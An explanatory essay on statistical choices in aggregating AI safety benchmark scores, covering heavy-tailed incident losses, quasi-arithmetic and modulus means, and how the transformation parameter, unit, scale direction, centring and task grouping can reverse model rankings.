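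Schaeffer and colleagues call the distribution of p heavy-tailed because of its left tail, near zero, though p always lies between 0 and 1. The number of attempts until the first success is fat-tailed in the strict sense, since it has no upper limit and has tail index b. If b = 0.5, for example, reducing the share of prompts without a success by a factor of ten takes 100 times as many attempts. The power law must end at some point on a real benchmark, because a finite list of prompts has a smallest p. If that smallest p is zero, as it is for most of Model D's prompts, the share levels off above zero.

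These prompts are also the hardest to measure. They add almost nothing to a violation rate based on one attempt per prompt, but they largely determine the rate after thousands of attempts. An evaluator who uses 1 − (1 − p)^k with a large k therefore relies on small probabilities that a short test records as zero. Schaeffer and colleagues address this by fitting a smooth distribution to all the estimates of p, including the number of problems with no successes. In tests on synthetic data, this recovered the exponent b much more accurately than fitting a line to the averages.

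### Losses from real incidents

Actuaries and risk researchers have estimated tail indices for many kinds of losses, and the review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) collects a number of these estimates. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026) adds one for cyber events that hit at least two organisations. Henderson and colleagues used a language model to find more than 150 such events in insurance claims from 2020 to 2024.

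| Losses | Estimated tail index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |
| Cyber events with several victims, by number of victims | 0.74 | Henderson and colleagues |
| Banks' operational losses, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |
| Marine losses of a French insurer | About 0.9 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |
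| Some fire losses | About 1 | *Infinite-mean models in risk management* |

Most of these estimates are below 1, which implies an infinite mean. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) reaches the same conclusion about cyber losses from 2008 to 2020, across business sectors and types of risk. It uses Hill's method, which takes the losses above a high threshold, divides each by the threshold and averages the logarithms of the results. The tail index is 1 divided by that average, so an average of 1.5 gives an index of 0.67.

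The estimates are less certain than they look. Six of the eight business lines in the banking study had an index below 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. For the cyber events, a power law passed Henderson and colleagues' goodness-of-fit test, but a log-normal distribution fitted about equally well. All the moments of a log-normal distribution are finite, so we can't tell from the data whether the mean is finite.

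A large gap between the mean and the median also doesn't settle whether a measurement has a fat tail. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes 963 malicious data breaches with a median loss of $0.5 million and a mean of $19 million. The mean is 38 times the median, but a log-normal distribution whose logarithms have a standard deviation of 2.7 would give the same ratio. The paper does treat an infinite mean as typical of cyber losses, citing earlier studies. Its data come from a commercial database of 165,545 records, fewer than 3% of which include a positive loss. If large losses are more likely to become public, the database will overstate how common they are.

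The index also depends on the unit. Henderson and colleagues counted victims, weighted to adjust for the number of claims in each year, because they couldn't determine the full economic loss from insurance claims. This count is a reasonable guide to cost, since the four known billion-dollar events in their period all ranked among the ten largest, but one of them ranked only seventh. They also cite evidence that the cost per record falls as data breaches get larger. If an event's total cost were proportional to the number of victims to the power 0.7, the index for dollars would be 0.74/0.7, or about 1.06, and the mean would be finite.

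Extrapolating from such data gives very uncertain estimates. Henderson and colleagues estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 MOVEit breach, the largest in their data, should occur about once every 206 years, but the standard deviation of that estimate across resampled data is 621 years.

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges that no dataset can prove that a mean is infinite. It cites deaths in earthquakes and pandemics as cases where infinite-mean models fit better overall than finite-mean ones, even though the number of deaths has a limit. Modellers can cut off the distribution at some maximum, but the mean then depends on the maximum they choose. With a tail index of 0.7, raising the maximum tenfold roughly doubles the mean.

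Malavasi and colleagues also tested whether the standard categories of cyber risk help to forecast the size of future losses. Forecasts that used the categories were often no better than forecasts that used randomly assigned categories or none, although the categories did help to forecast how often events happen. The result suggests that most of the variation in harm can lie within categories, so giving each hazard category in a benchmark its own severity may miss most of that variation. AI hazards may differ more from each other than types of cyberattack do, however.

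### Harm from AI incidents

No comparable tail index seems to exist for AI incidents. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed. They estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the largest losses appear to have grown. Their examples range from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot made up in 2022 to recent lawsuits over deaths.

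A growing maximum is weak evidence that the tail has become fatter, because larger samples tend to contain larger maximums. With a tail index of 1, doubling the number of incidents doubles the typical size of the largest one. Trout and colleagues' index of incidents roughly doubled each year. Their argument about concentration is stronger. Three companies supply the underlying models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm many customers at once, as a flaw in widely used software can.

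The best-known severity data for AI can't yield a tail index because the ratings are ordinal. They come from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to rate the harm in publicly reported incidents. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed 1,498 of these incidents, with ratings from 0 to 5. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents had a rating of 1 and only ten had a rating of 5, which looks like a long tail. But according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* page, the lowest level also includes incidents with no reported harm of that type, so many of the 1,166 may involve no financial loss.

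Giudici and colleagues also calculate how concentrated the ratings are, and environmental harm ranks highest. Their index measures how unevenly the incidents are spread over the five levels. It can be high because nearly all of them are at the bottom, so this result is not a sign of a fat tail. Environmental harm has the lowest score on their separate measure of direct severity.

Reporting is also voluntary, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* lists as a source of sampling bias. In spot checks for *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) found that the language model's rating may differ from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

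An error of one point can mean a difference of billions of dollars. MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a similar five-level scale in a survey of experts. Its level 2 covers financial losses from $10,000 to $1 million, level 3 covers losses up to $100 million, level 4 covers losses up to $10 billion, and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Ten AI incidents that each cost $100 billion would have been widely noticed, so the tracker must either use lower thresholds or have rated some incidents too high.

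Each middle level of the survey's scale covers a hundredfold range of losses, so a rating is roughly the logarithm of the loss. The ratings therefore already compress the losses about as much as the modulus transformation does at λ = 0, and transforming the ratings before averaging would compress the losses a second time.

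## What an average of transformed scores measures

A transformed score no longer has a familiar unit. At λ = 0, a model with a violation rate of 6% on every task has an average of 1.95, which is hard to interpret until the inverse formula converts it back to 6%. Converting the average back restores the unit, but the result is a different kind of average from the plain mean of the original scores and can rank models differently.

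### A family of means

Mathematicians call this kind of average a *quasi-arithmetic mean*. Let f be a continuous function that either always rises or always falls. The quasi-arithmetic mean of the values x₁ to xₙ is the number M for which

f(M) = (f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ)) / n

Each choice of f gives a different mean:

| f(x) | Mean |
|---|---|
| x | Arithmetic (the plain mean) |
| log x | Geometric (the nth root of the product) |
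| 1/x | Harmonic |
| x^p | Power mean with exponent p |
| Modulus transformation | Modulus mean |

Kolmogorov and Nagumo independently proved in 1930 that these means are the only averaging rules that meet five conditions. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, sets them out:

- The order of the values doesn't matter.
- A small change in a value causes only a small change in the average.
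- Raising any value raises the average.
- The average of identical values is that value.
- Replacing every value in a group with the group's own average leaves the overall average unchanged.

The median fails the third condition, for example, because raising the largest value doesn't affect it. The theorem leaves the choice of f open.

Replacing every score with M also leaves the sum of the transformed scores unchanged. If a model's modulus mean is 3%, the evaluator is treating it as exactly as safe as a model with a rate of 3% on every task. An evaluator who disagrees that the two are equally safe would need a different f.

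For scores that are never negative, the modulus mean is the power mean of x + 1 with exponent λ, minus 1. The other constants in John and Draper's formula have no effect because, as Marichal notes, multiplying f by a constant or adding one to it gives the same mean. At λ = 0, the modulus mean is the geometric mean of x + 1, minus 1. Adding 1 prevents a single score of zero from making the whole mean zero. Violation rates of 0, 50, 50 and 50% have a geometric mean of 0, which would make the model look perfect, but their modulus mean at λ = 0 is 18.1%.

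The added 1 also makes the modulus mean depend on the unit. At λ = 0, the modulus mean of 1 cm and 7 cm is 3 cm, but if the same lengths are written as 10 mm and 70 mm, it is 26.9 mm. The geometric mean is the same length in both units. Among quasi-arithmetic means of positive numbers, only the power means, which include the geometric mean, are unaffected by a change of unit. *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property* (2014) gives a short proof of this classical result. Of the power means, only the plain mean is also unaffected by a change of zero point.

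### An example with two winners

Suppose we test a new pair of models, A and B, on four safety tasks. Model A has violation rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 29%, and Model B has 6% on all four. The plain mean is 8% for A and 6% for B, so B looks safer.

At λ = 0, A's transformed rates are 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 and 3.40, with a mean of 1.37. B's mean is 1.95, so now A looks safer. This table shows the means for several values of λ, converted back to percentages:

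| λ | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.1% | 6% | B |
| 1 | 8.0% | 6% | B |
| 0.7 | 6.04% | 6% | B |
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 6% | A |
| 0 | 2.9% | 6% | A |
| −1 | 1.6% | 6% | A |

For any λ other than 0, the models tie when 3 · 2^λ + 30^λ = 4 · 7^λ, which happens only at λ ≈ 0.693. (The two sides are also equal at λ = 0, but the transformation is logarithmic there and A's mean is lower.) There is only one tie because a power mean of unequal values falls as its exponent falls, so A's mean drops from near 29% at very high λ to near 1% at very low λ, while B's stays at 6%.

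### Comparisons that no transformation can reverse

Some pairs of models come out in the same order under every increasing transformation. To find out, sort each model's rates from lowest to highest and compare them position by position. If one model's sorted rates are nowhere above the other's, its transformed rates aren't either, and so its mean can't be higher. Here is an example with two more invented models:

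| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 3% | 7% | 12% | 1% | 1, 3, 7, 12 |
| Model F | 2% | 4% | 8% | 13% | 2, 4, 8, 13 |

When each model's rates are sorted, Model E's are lower in every position, so its mean is lower under every increasing transformation. Its plain mean is 5.75%, compared with 6.75% for Model F, and its modulus mean at λ = 0 is 4.4%, compared with 5.6%. Yet F has the lower rate on three of the four tasks. This is possible because sorting ignores which rate belongs to which task, as does any mean that weights the tasks equally.

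If each of two models is lower in some positions, then for each model there is an increasing transformation that favours it. For A and B, a function that rises mostly between 1% and 6% favours A, and one that rises mostly between 6% and 29% favours B.

Economists call the sorting condition *first-order stochastic dominance*. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2023) proposes using it to choose between models, but finds that it often can't order them. It therefore recommends *second-order* dominance, which compares the averages of the worst results. Applied to violation rates, the test is as follows:

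| Tasks included | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst task | 29% | 6% |
| Worst two | 15% | 6% |
| Worst three | 10.3% | 6% |
| All four | 8% | 6% |

B is lower in every row, so it wins under every increasing transformation that is convex, meaning its slope never decreases as the rate rises. A transformation can favour A only if its slope decreases somewhere, as the modulus transformation's does when λ is below 1.

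### Should concentrated failures count as safer?

A function is *concave* if its slope decreases as its input increases. Averaging violation rates after a concave transformation gives a model a better score if its failures are concentrated in one task. Rates of 6, 6, 6 and 6% have the same plain mean as rates of 0, 0, 0 and 24%, but at λ = 0 the first set has a modulus mean of 6% and the second 1.2%. A developer could also raise one task's rate from 29% to 34% and lower another's from 6% to 5% without changing the modulus mean.

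The transformation affects which failures are worth fixing. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) shows that the quickest simple way to move a model to the top of a ranking is to train it on the datasets where its score can improve most. At λ = 0, lowering a failure rate from 1% to zero improves the average as much as lowering one from 29% to 14%, so a developer who wants a better ranking has a reason to work on tasks the model already handles well.

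AI researchers who use concave transformations usually want the opposite effect, and they get it because their scores are higher for better models. *ATLAS* (2026), a test of how models handle long texts, uses the harmonic mean to penalise uneven results. Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have a plain mean of 70 and a harmonic mean of 54 (the paper misprints it as 50.6). But if the same results are expressed as failure rates of 10%, 10% and 70%, their harmonic mean is 14%, equivalent to a score of 86.

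In *PRISM-VLM* (2026), a benchmark for small models that process images and text, the harmonic mean gives each score an effective weight proportional to 1 divided by its square. A score of 30 therefore has nine times the weight of a score of 90. The modulus mean of violation rates instead gives worse results less weight. At λ = 0, an extra percentage point on A's 29% task counts one-fifteenth as much as an extra point on one of its 1% tasks.

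*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) applies power means to ratings of ten cognitive abilities. GPT-5's overall score falls from 58% with the plain mean to 16% with the geometric mean, mainly because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The size of the drop depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zero. Substituting 1% would give a geometric mean of about 40%.

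Whether A or B ranks higher can also depend on the direction of the scale. A's rates of safe responses are 99, 99, 99 and 71%, and B's is 94% on every task. At λ = 0, the modulus means of these rates are 91.1% for A and 94% for B, so B ranks higher. An evaluator who transforms HELM's scores, where higher means safer, would penalise concentrated failures, while one who transforms violation rates with the same λ would reward them.

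A safety assessor should choose between these based on how people will use the model. If users send 100 requests for each task, A produces 32 violations and B produces 24, so B is safer as long as all violations are equally harmful. Attackers who can choose the task widen the gap, because they will choose the one where A fails 29% of the time.

Some assessors look only at the worst violation. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests AI models that control robots, has a severity index that rates the depth of each violation from 0 to 1, keeps the worst one in each run and averages over runs. Unlike a pass-or-fail score, the index distinguishes a contact force of 201 newtons from one of 500 when the limit is 200. The upper limit of 1 compresses extreme violations, but obeying one rule can't make up for breaking another in the same run.

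One reason to prefer A is that an operator may be able to block the one topic where it fails. If a filter stops 90% of the violations on one task, A's plain mean can fall from 8% to 1.5%, but B's only from 6% to 4.7%. However, the operator has to know which task to filter, and a single transformed mean doesn't show that. Testing both models with the filter in place would measure the benefit directly, without choosing a λ.

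A concave function also suits harms that can happen only once, such as leaking a password, if the evaluator applies the function to each prompt's failure probability.

### The effect of grouping prompts

Most safety benchmarks start from pass-or-fail results. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. Transforming such results one at a time can't change a ranking. If a safe response counts as 0 and a violation as 1, the only transformed values are f(0) and f(1). A model with an overall violation rate of p then has the average

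f(0) + p · (f(1) − f(0))

This is a straight line in p, so every increasing transformation ranks the models by their overall violation rates. The transformation can change the order only if the evaluator first groups the prompts into tasks and calculates a rate for each.

The models' ranking then depends partly on how their responses are grouped into tasks. Suppose each of the four tasks has 100 prompts and each model answers every prompt once. The table shows the modulus means at λ = 0 when the same 400 responses per model are grouped in four ways. In the last row, each response is its own task, so its rate is either 0 or 100%.

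| Grouping | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task of 400 prompts | 8% | 6% | B |
| Two tasks of 200 (A has 1% and 15%) | 4.7% | 6% | A |
| Four tasks of 100 | 2.9% | 6% | A |
| 400 tasks of one prompt | 0.45% | 0.32% | B |

When λ is below 1 and each task's weight is proportional to its number of prompts, splitting a task either lowers the modulus mean or leaves it unchanged. If A's 29% task consists of two halves with rates of 0% and 58%, reporting them separately lowers A's mean from 2.9% to 1.8%, even though no response has changed.

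Designers often group prompts for reasons unrelated to averaging. *RePolicy* (2026), which describes a system for detecting unsafe behaviour by AI agents, gives equal weight to six benchmarks with between 289 and 2,653 examples each. One example in the smallest therefore counts about nine times as much as one in the largest. The paper also reports a pooled score, but not as its main result. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a computer-vision benchmark that includes two tasks built from the same images, which gives those images extra weight. It mentions averaging within each subject area first as one solution. An evaluator who also transforms the scores would have to decide whether to do so before or after that step.

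The same responses can also be grouped in several reasonable ways. AILuminate assigns a violation to the prompt's hazard, although Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about defamation can produce a response that helps with a different crime. They also suggest that future versions could grade responses by the type of user or the jailbreaking technique. Suppose the 400 prompts use four jailbreaking techniques equally often, and A's 32 violations are spread evenly among them. When the responses are grouped by technique, A has a violation rate of 8% on every task. If B still has 6% on each, B wins at every λ, whereas A wins at λ = 0 when they are grouped by hazard.

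### Less noise, but a different quantity

The main argument for transforming scores is that no single task should decide the result. Dehghani and colleagues explain that a few Atari games can dominate a game-playing system's mean score because the system scores orders of magnitude higher than humans on them.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) uses the geometric mean to reduce a similar imbalance in the energy that language models use on seven benchmarks. When the researchers added up the energy, a coding benchmark accounted for 27–36% of the variation between setups and an instruction-following benchmark for only 3–7%. With the geometric mean, each benchmark accounted for 9–20%, closer to an equal share. The change had little effect on the rankings.

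Equal influence makes sense there because a benchmark with twice as many questions uses about twice as much energy, and the number of questions is arbitrary. The geometric mean cancels this effect, since the extra questions multiply every model's energy use by about the same factor. Violation rates are percentages, so adding prompts doesn't inflate them, and this argument for the geometric mean doesn't apply to them.

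The geometric mean has a stronger justification for ratios to a reference system. Suppose one system has violation rates of 1% and 4% on two hazards and another has 2% on both. Relative to the second system, the first has ratios of 0.5 and 2. Their plain mean is 1.25, so the first looks 25% worse. Relative to the first, the second has ratios of 2 and 0.5, so it also looks 25% worse. The geometric mean is 1 whichever system is the reference. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for such data in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986), an article on computer performance. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, uses it for relative errors and limits each one to between 0.01 and 100. The modulus mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.12 at λ = 0, so it also makes each system look worse than the other.

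Transforming can also reduce random error. With 100 prompts per task, B leads A in the plain mean by only about 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance. At λ = 0, A leads instead, by about 2.1 standard errors, which is less likely to be chance.

The error that remains after the transformation comes mostly from different tasks. A's 29% task causes 87% of the sampling variance of its plain mean but only 3% of the variance of its transformed mean. Nearly all of the other 97% comes from the three 1% tasks, where a second violation in 100 responses raises the transformed score from 0.69 to 1.10.

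Transforming the scores also introduces a bias. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) treats a model's aggregate as an unknown quantity that the test results estimate. If the task scores are correct on average over repeated tests, so is any weighted mean of the untransformed scores. This isn't true of a mean of transformed scores. At λ = 0, a true rate of 1% corresponds to a transformed score of 0.69. The average transformed score would be 0.57 in tests with 100 prompts and 0.34 in tests with 20, so shorter tests make such a model look safer.

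An *estimand* is the quantity that a calculation is meant to estimate. *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that organise information, computes a combined score for each task before averaging, because multiplying the averaged components "would change the estimand". Transforming violation rates before averaging also changes the estimand, so a more precise estimate is useful only if the assessor wants the new quantity.

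Smith (1988) made this objection to the geometric mean in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, arguing that a computer should be judged by how long it takes to do its work. Smith used an example from Fleming and Wallace's own article. The table shows the running times, in an unspecified unit, of two programs that make up 60% and 40% of the workload.

| | Processor X | Processor Y | Processor Z |
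|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 (60%) | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Program 2 (40%) | 40 | 80 | 20 |
| Weighted plain mean | 28 | 38 | 32 |
| Weighted geometric mean | 26.4 | 23.0 | 30.3 |

Processor Y is the fastest by the geometric mean but takes the longest to run this workload. Smith accepted that the geometric mean gives the same ranking whichever machine is the reference, but called it "consistently wrong". If each violation does the same harm, violations add up as running times do, and Model A's 32 do more harm than B's 24 however the scores are transformed.

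If the tasks shouldn't count equally, an evaluator can weight them directly. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. The last column below is recalculated from their inputs because two of their printed results don't match the formula.

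| Type of request | Not refused | Share of real queries | Expected per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,014 |

Sexual content accounts for 85% of the total because users ask for it most, even though the model refuses those requests more often than requests about violence. Compressing the last column would hide that. An assessor who thinks that one response about violence does more harm than one with sexual content would need severity weights to reflect this.

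## Choosing the parameter, the centre and the unit

Model A has violation rates of 1%, 1%, 1% and 29% on four tasks, and Model B has a rate of 6% on every task. At λ = 0, A looks safer if the evaluator enters these rates as percentages, but B looks safer if the evaluator enters them as proportions or transforms the percentages of safe answers instead. The table shows the modulus means, converted back to percentages.

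| Scores entered | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations in percent (1, 1, 1, 29 against 6) | 2.9% | 6% | A |
| Violations as proportions (0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.29 against 0.06) | 7.4% | 6% | B |
| Safe answers in percent (99, 99, 99, 71 against 94) | 91.1% | 94% | B |

A value of λ is therefore only part of an averaging rule. The evaluator also has to choose the scale's unit, direction and zero point.

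### The unit and the added 1

The first two rows differ because of the 1 in the formula log(x + 1). With percentages it stands for one percentage point, and with proportions it stands for 100. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, give the general identity:

log(1 + ax) = log a + log(1/a + x)

Multiplying every score by *a* therefore has the same effect on a ranking as replacing the added 1 with 1/*a*. Converting percentages to proportions sets *a* to 0.01, so the added constant becomes 100 percentage points.

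A constant that large almost removes the compression. Adding 1 to rates of 1% and 29% gives 2 and 30, a ratio of 15, while adding 100 gives 101 and 129, a ratio of only 1.3. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over such a short range, so A's mean of 7.4% is close to its plain mean of 8%. The two models tie when the constant is about 20.8 percentage points. Switching from percentages to proportions also changes the λ at which they tie, from 0.69 to about −2.56.

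Very small units cause a different problem by making zeros count for more. Suppose Model G has violation rates of 0% and 5% on two tasks and Model H has 0.1% and 3%. With percentages and λ = 0, their modulus means are 1.4% and 1.1%, so H looks safer. With violations per 10,000 responses, the means are equivalent to 0.21% and 0.57%, so G looks safer. If each task has 1,000 prompts, H's rate of 0.1% is a single violation, and without it H would look safer in the smaller unit too.

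Chen and Roth studied this problem in economics, where researchers often apply log(1 + x) or the similar inverse hyperbolic sine to outcomes that can be zero, such as earnings. They proved that if a treatment changes the share of zeros, a researcher can obtain an average effect of any size by choosing the unit. They also reran the analyses in ten published papers after multiplying the outcome by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. In five of them, the estimated effect changed by more than 100%.

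For a λ between 0 and 1, an evaluator can instead average x^λ, without the added 1. This gives the same ranking in every unit and accepts zeros. However, the curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the first violation on a task counts very heavily.

### The direction of the scale

The transformation compresses scores far from zero, which are the bad results if the scores are violation rates and the good results if they are rates of safe answers. At λ = 0, a percentage point on A's worst task counts one-fifteenth as much as a point on its other tasks when violation rates are used, but 1.4 times as much when rates of safe answers are used.

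The compression is also weaker in the second case, since 71 and 99 are both far from zero. A's modulus mean of 91.1% is less than one point below its plain mean of 92%. When λ is 1 or less, the transformation is a concave function of the safe rate, so it penalises violations convexly. B is safer under every convex penalty, so it scores higher than A in any unit.

### The centre

Evaluators sometimes subtract a baseline, such as a reference system's violation rate, before averaging. If every model has the same baseline on a given task, this doesn't change the order of plain means, but it can change the order of transformed means. The modulus transformation is symmetric around zero and steepest there, so after the subtraction, differences close to the baseline count most.

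Suppose the reference system has the same violation rate on all four tasks. The table gives the average transformed difference at λ = 0 for two possible reference systems. Lower is safer.

| Reference rate | A's differences | A's average | B's differences | B's average | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4, −4, −4, 24 | −0.40 | 1 on every task | 0.69 | A |
| 10% | −9, −9, −9, 19 | −0.98 | −4 on every task | −1.61 | B |

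With the 5% reference, A and B are on opposite sides of zero on the first three tasks, where the curve is steep. A leads by 2.30 on each of these tasks, or 6.91 in total, while B leads by 2.53 on the fourth. With the 10% reference, both models are below zero on the first three tasks, and A's lead shrinks to 0.69 per task. The models are now on opposite sides of zero on the fourth task, where B's lead grows to 4.61, more than twice A's total.

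A baseline set at the median score on each task also depends on which models are in the table. With only A and B, the medians are 3.5% on three tasks and 17.5% on the fourth, and A looks safer at λ = 0. Adding three models that score 29% on every task raises all four medians to 29%, and B then looks safer.

Centring also puts violation rates on both sides of zero, and the transformation treats the two sides alike. *Adaptively Transformed Mixed Model Prediction of General Finite Population Parameters* (2017) points out that, because of this symmetry, John and Draper's formula may not remove skewness.

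Statisticians often standardise data before transforming them, which sets both the centre and the unit. In *Transforming variables to central normality*, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2020) subtract the median and divide by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. The result is the same whether the evaluator used percentages or proportions, but it depends on the other scores in the dataset. The method also fails when applied to Model A's scores alone, because three of the four are equal, which would mean dividing by a median absolute deviation of zero.

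### Fitting λ by maximum likelihood

The standard statistical method chooses the λ that makes the transformed scores look most like a sample from a normal distribution. If the transformed scores are normal, the probability density of an original score x is the normal density at T(x) multiplied by the slope of T at x. The product of these slopes over all the scores is the Jacobian. For the modulus transformation, the Jacobian is the product of (|xᵢ| + 1)^(λ−1), as *Bayesian transformation family selection* shows.

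The calculation follows the steps that Box and Cox set out for their own family:

1. Pick a trial value of λ and transform all n scores.
2. Calculate the variance v(λ) of the transformed scores, dividing by n.
3. Calculate L(λ) = −(n/2) · log v(λ) + (λ − 1) · Σ log(|xᵢ| + 1). The first term comes from the normal density and the second from the Jacobian.
4. Repeat with other values of λ and keep the one with the highest L.

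An approximate 95% confidence interval for λ contains all values whose L is within 1.92 of the maximum. The geostatistics library GSTools can fit the modulus transformation by maximum likelihood, but it uses λ = 1 by default.

Here is the calculation for A, B and the three models with 29% on every task. It treats their 20 scores, in percent, as one sample.

| λ | Variance | Normal term | Jacobian term | L |
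|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | −0.4 | −54.1 | −54.4 |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | −23.8 | −27.0 | −50.8 |
| 1 | 146 | −49.8 | 0 | −49.8 |
| 1.5 | 2,362 | −77.7 | 27.0 | −50.6 |

Without the Jacobian term, lower values of λ would always look better here because they shrink the numbers and so reduce the variance. The likelihood with this term is highest at λ = 1.00 (no transformation), where B comes out safer. But the confidence interval for λ runs from about 0.3 to 1.8 and includes some values that favour A and others that favour B, so 20 scores aren't enough to settle the order.

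Now suppose the evaluator adds a sixth model, which scores 95% on every task, and refits λ. The estimate falls to 0.29, and the upper end of its confidence interval is about 0.64, below the value at which A and B tie. Although neither A's nor B's scores have changed, A's modulus mean drops from 8.0% to 3.9% while B's stays at 6%, so A is now ahead.

### Normality is the wrong target

Maximum likelihood finds a scale on which the scores have a convenient shape, but it uses no information about how much harm a violation does, which determines whether A or B is safer. Box and Cox warned against following their method blindly. They argued that a statistical model both defines the quantity of interest and makes assumptions that help to estimate it, and that the quantity of interest should come first when the two conflict. They noted that the plain mean determines the long-run total of things that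 add up, such as the yield of a factory's batches, whatever the shape of the distribution. Violations that do equal harm add up in the same way.

The method also has a problem with outliers, since Raymaekers and Rousseeuw show that a single one can move the estimate of λ arbitrarily far. One of their examples is the fuel economy of 297 cars. Most of the values roughly follow a normal distribution, but three cars that run mainly on plug-in batteries have far higher fuel economy. These three pull the Box-Cox estimate down to −0.11, which makes the transformation close to a logarithm. A robust method, which gives outliers little or no weight, estimates λ at 0.84.

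Unusually low values can also affect the estimate of λ. Atkinson and colleagues took ratings of how ill 53 psychiatric patients were and changed three of the smallest to 1, which raised the estimate from about 0 to about 0.5.

Because of this sensitivity, a very bad score in a safety table can reduce its own influence. If A's worst rate in the table of 20 scores rises from 29% to 95%, A's plain mean rises from 8% to 24.5%. But the fitted λ falls from 1.00 to 0.37, so A's modulus mean rises only from 8.0% to 8.7%.

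A robust fit largely avoids this, but Raymaekers and Rousseeuw's method can fail when about 15% of the data are outliers, or two tasks out of twelve. It also still chooses λ to make the data close to normal, at least in the middle. If that λ is near 1, the outlier keeps nearly all its influence on the average, whether or not it should.

### Better ways to choose

An evaluator can sometimes derive the rule from the decision that the scores will inform. For harms that happen only once, such as a leaked password, the earlier model, in which the number of attempts per user follows a geometric distribution, gives λ = −1 and also determines the unit. If users make 100 attempts on average, each prompt's failure probability is expressed in percent, and if they make 1,000, it is expressed in failures per thousand. The decision also determines the direction and the centre.

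When no such model is available, Chen and Roth suggest deciding explicitly how much a change from zero should count relative to a proportional change from a higher value. At λ = 0 with scores in percentages, going from 0% to 1% counts as much as going from 1% to 3%, from 3% to 7% or from 7% to 15%. If the same scores are entered as proportions, going from 0% to 100% counts as only one such step. An evaluator can ask safety experts whether either weighting matches their view of the harm, though Chen and Roth acknowledge that people may disagree.

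Another option is to fit the transformation to human judgements. Chi, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *WOW*, do this for WoWBench, a benchmark for AI models that generate videos of robots carrying out instructions. They use fixed limits to rescale each measure to 0–1, with higher always better, which settles the unit, the centre and the direction. They then apply a curve with one parameter (a power, logit or tanh function, not the modulus transformation). Using cross-validation on a fixed development set, they choose the parameter that gives the highest correlation with human ratings, and keep it fixed for all later evaluations.

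Chi and colleagues use the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and break ties with Spearman's rank correlation. Spearman's correlation can't break these ties, because all three curves are strictly increasing and so leave the ranks unchanged. Nor can any other measure of agreement that uses only the order of the scores on one task.

For a safety average, asking people to compare whole sets of scores would be more informative. Judging B safer than A implies a λ above 0.69 when the rates are in percent, and judging A safer implies a lower one. Several comparisons would narrow the range, or show that no single λ fits people's judgements.

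Evaluators can also report results under several rules. *ATLAS* compares four ways of combining its category scores across 26 models. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises measurements of models' internal activity, found that one of its rankings partly reversed when it used the minimum. It recommends justifying and reporting the choice of rule. When comparing two models, the clearest result to report is the λ at which their order changes.

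Using a range of λ still requires choosing a unit. A wins for about 85% of the range from −1 to 1 when the scores are percentages, but B wins for the whole range when they are proportions. The share of the range that favours a model therefore doesn't measure how strong the case for that model is.

### Choosing after seeing the results

A developer who has already seen the scores can look for a rule that favours its own model. Two units, two directions and a λ of 0 or 0.5 give eight rules for comparing A and B. Only two of them favour A, but A's developer could report one of these, "the average log violation rate, in percent", which wouldn't look unusual. Promising to fit λ by maximum likelihood doesn't prevent this, because the developer could still change the fitted value by adding an old model with a 95% violation rate to the comparison.

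Less deliberate choices can also change a ranking. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits its own ranking of language models, in which some prompts had been measured more than once. A different, equally defensible analysis of the repeated measurements changed the rank of three models, with one rising from sixth to fourth.

A's developer might point out that the result at λ = 0 is more statistically significant than the result for the plain mean, but this is because it compares a different quantity. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that no rescoring or aggregation can increase the evidence that test results carry about a model's safety.

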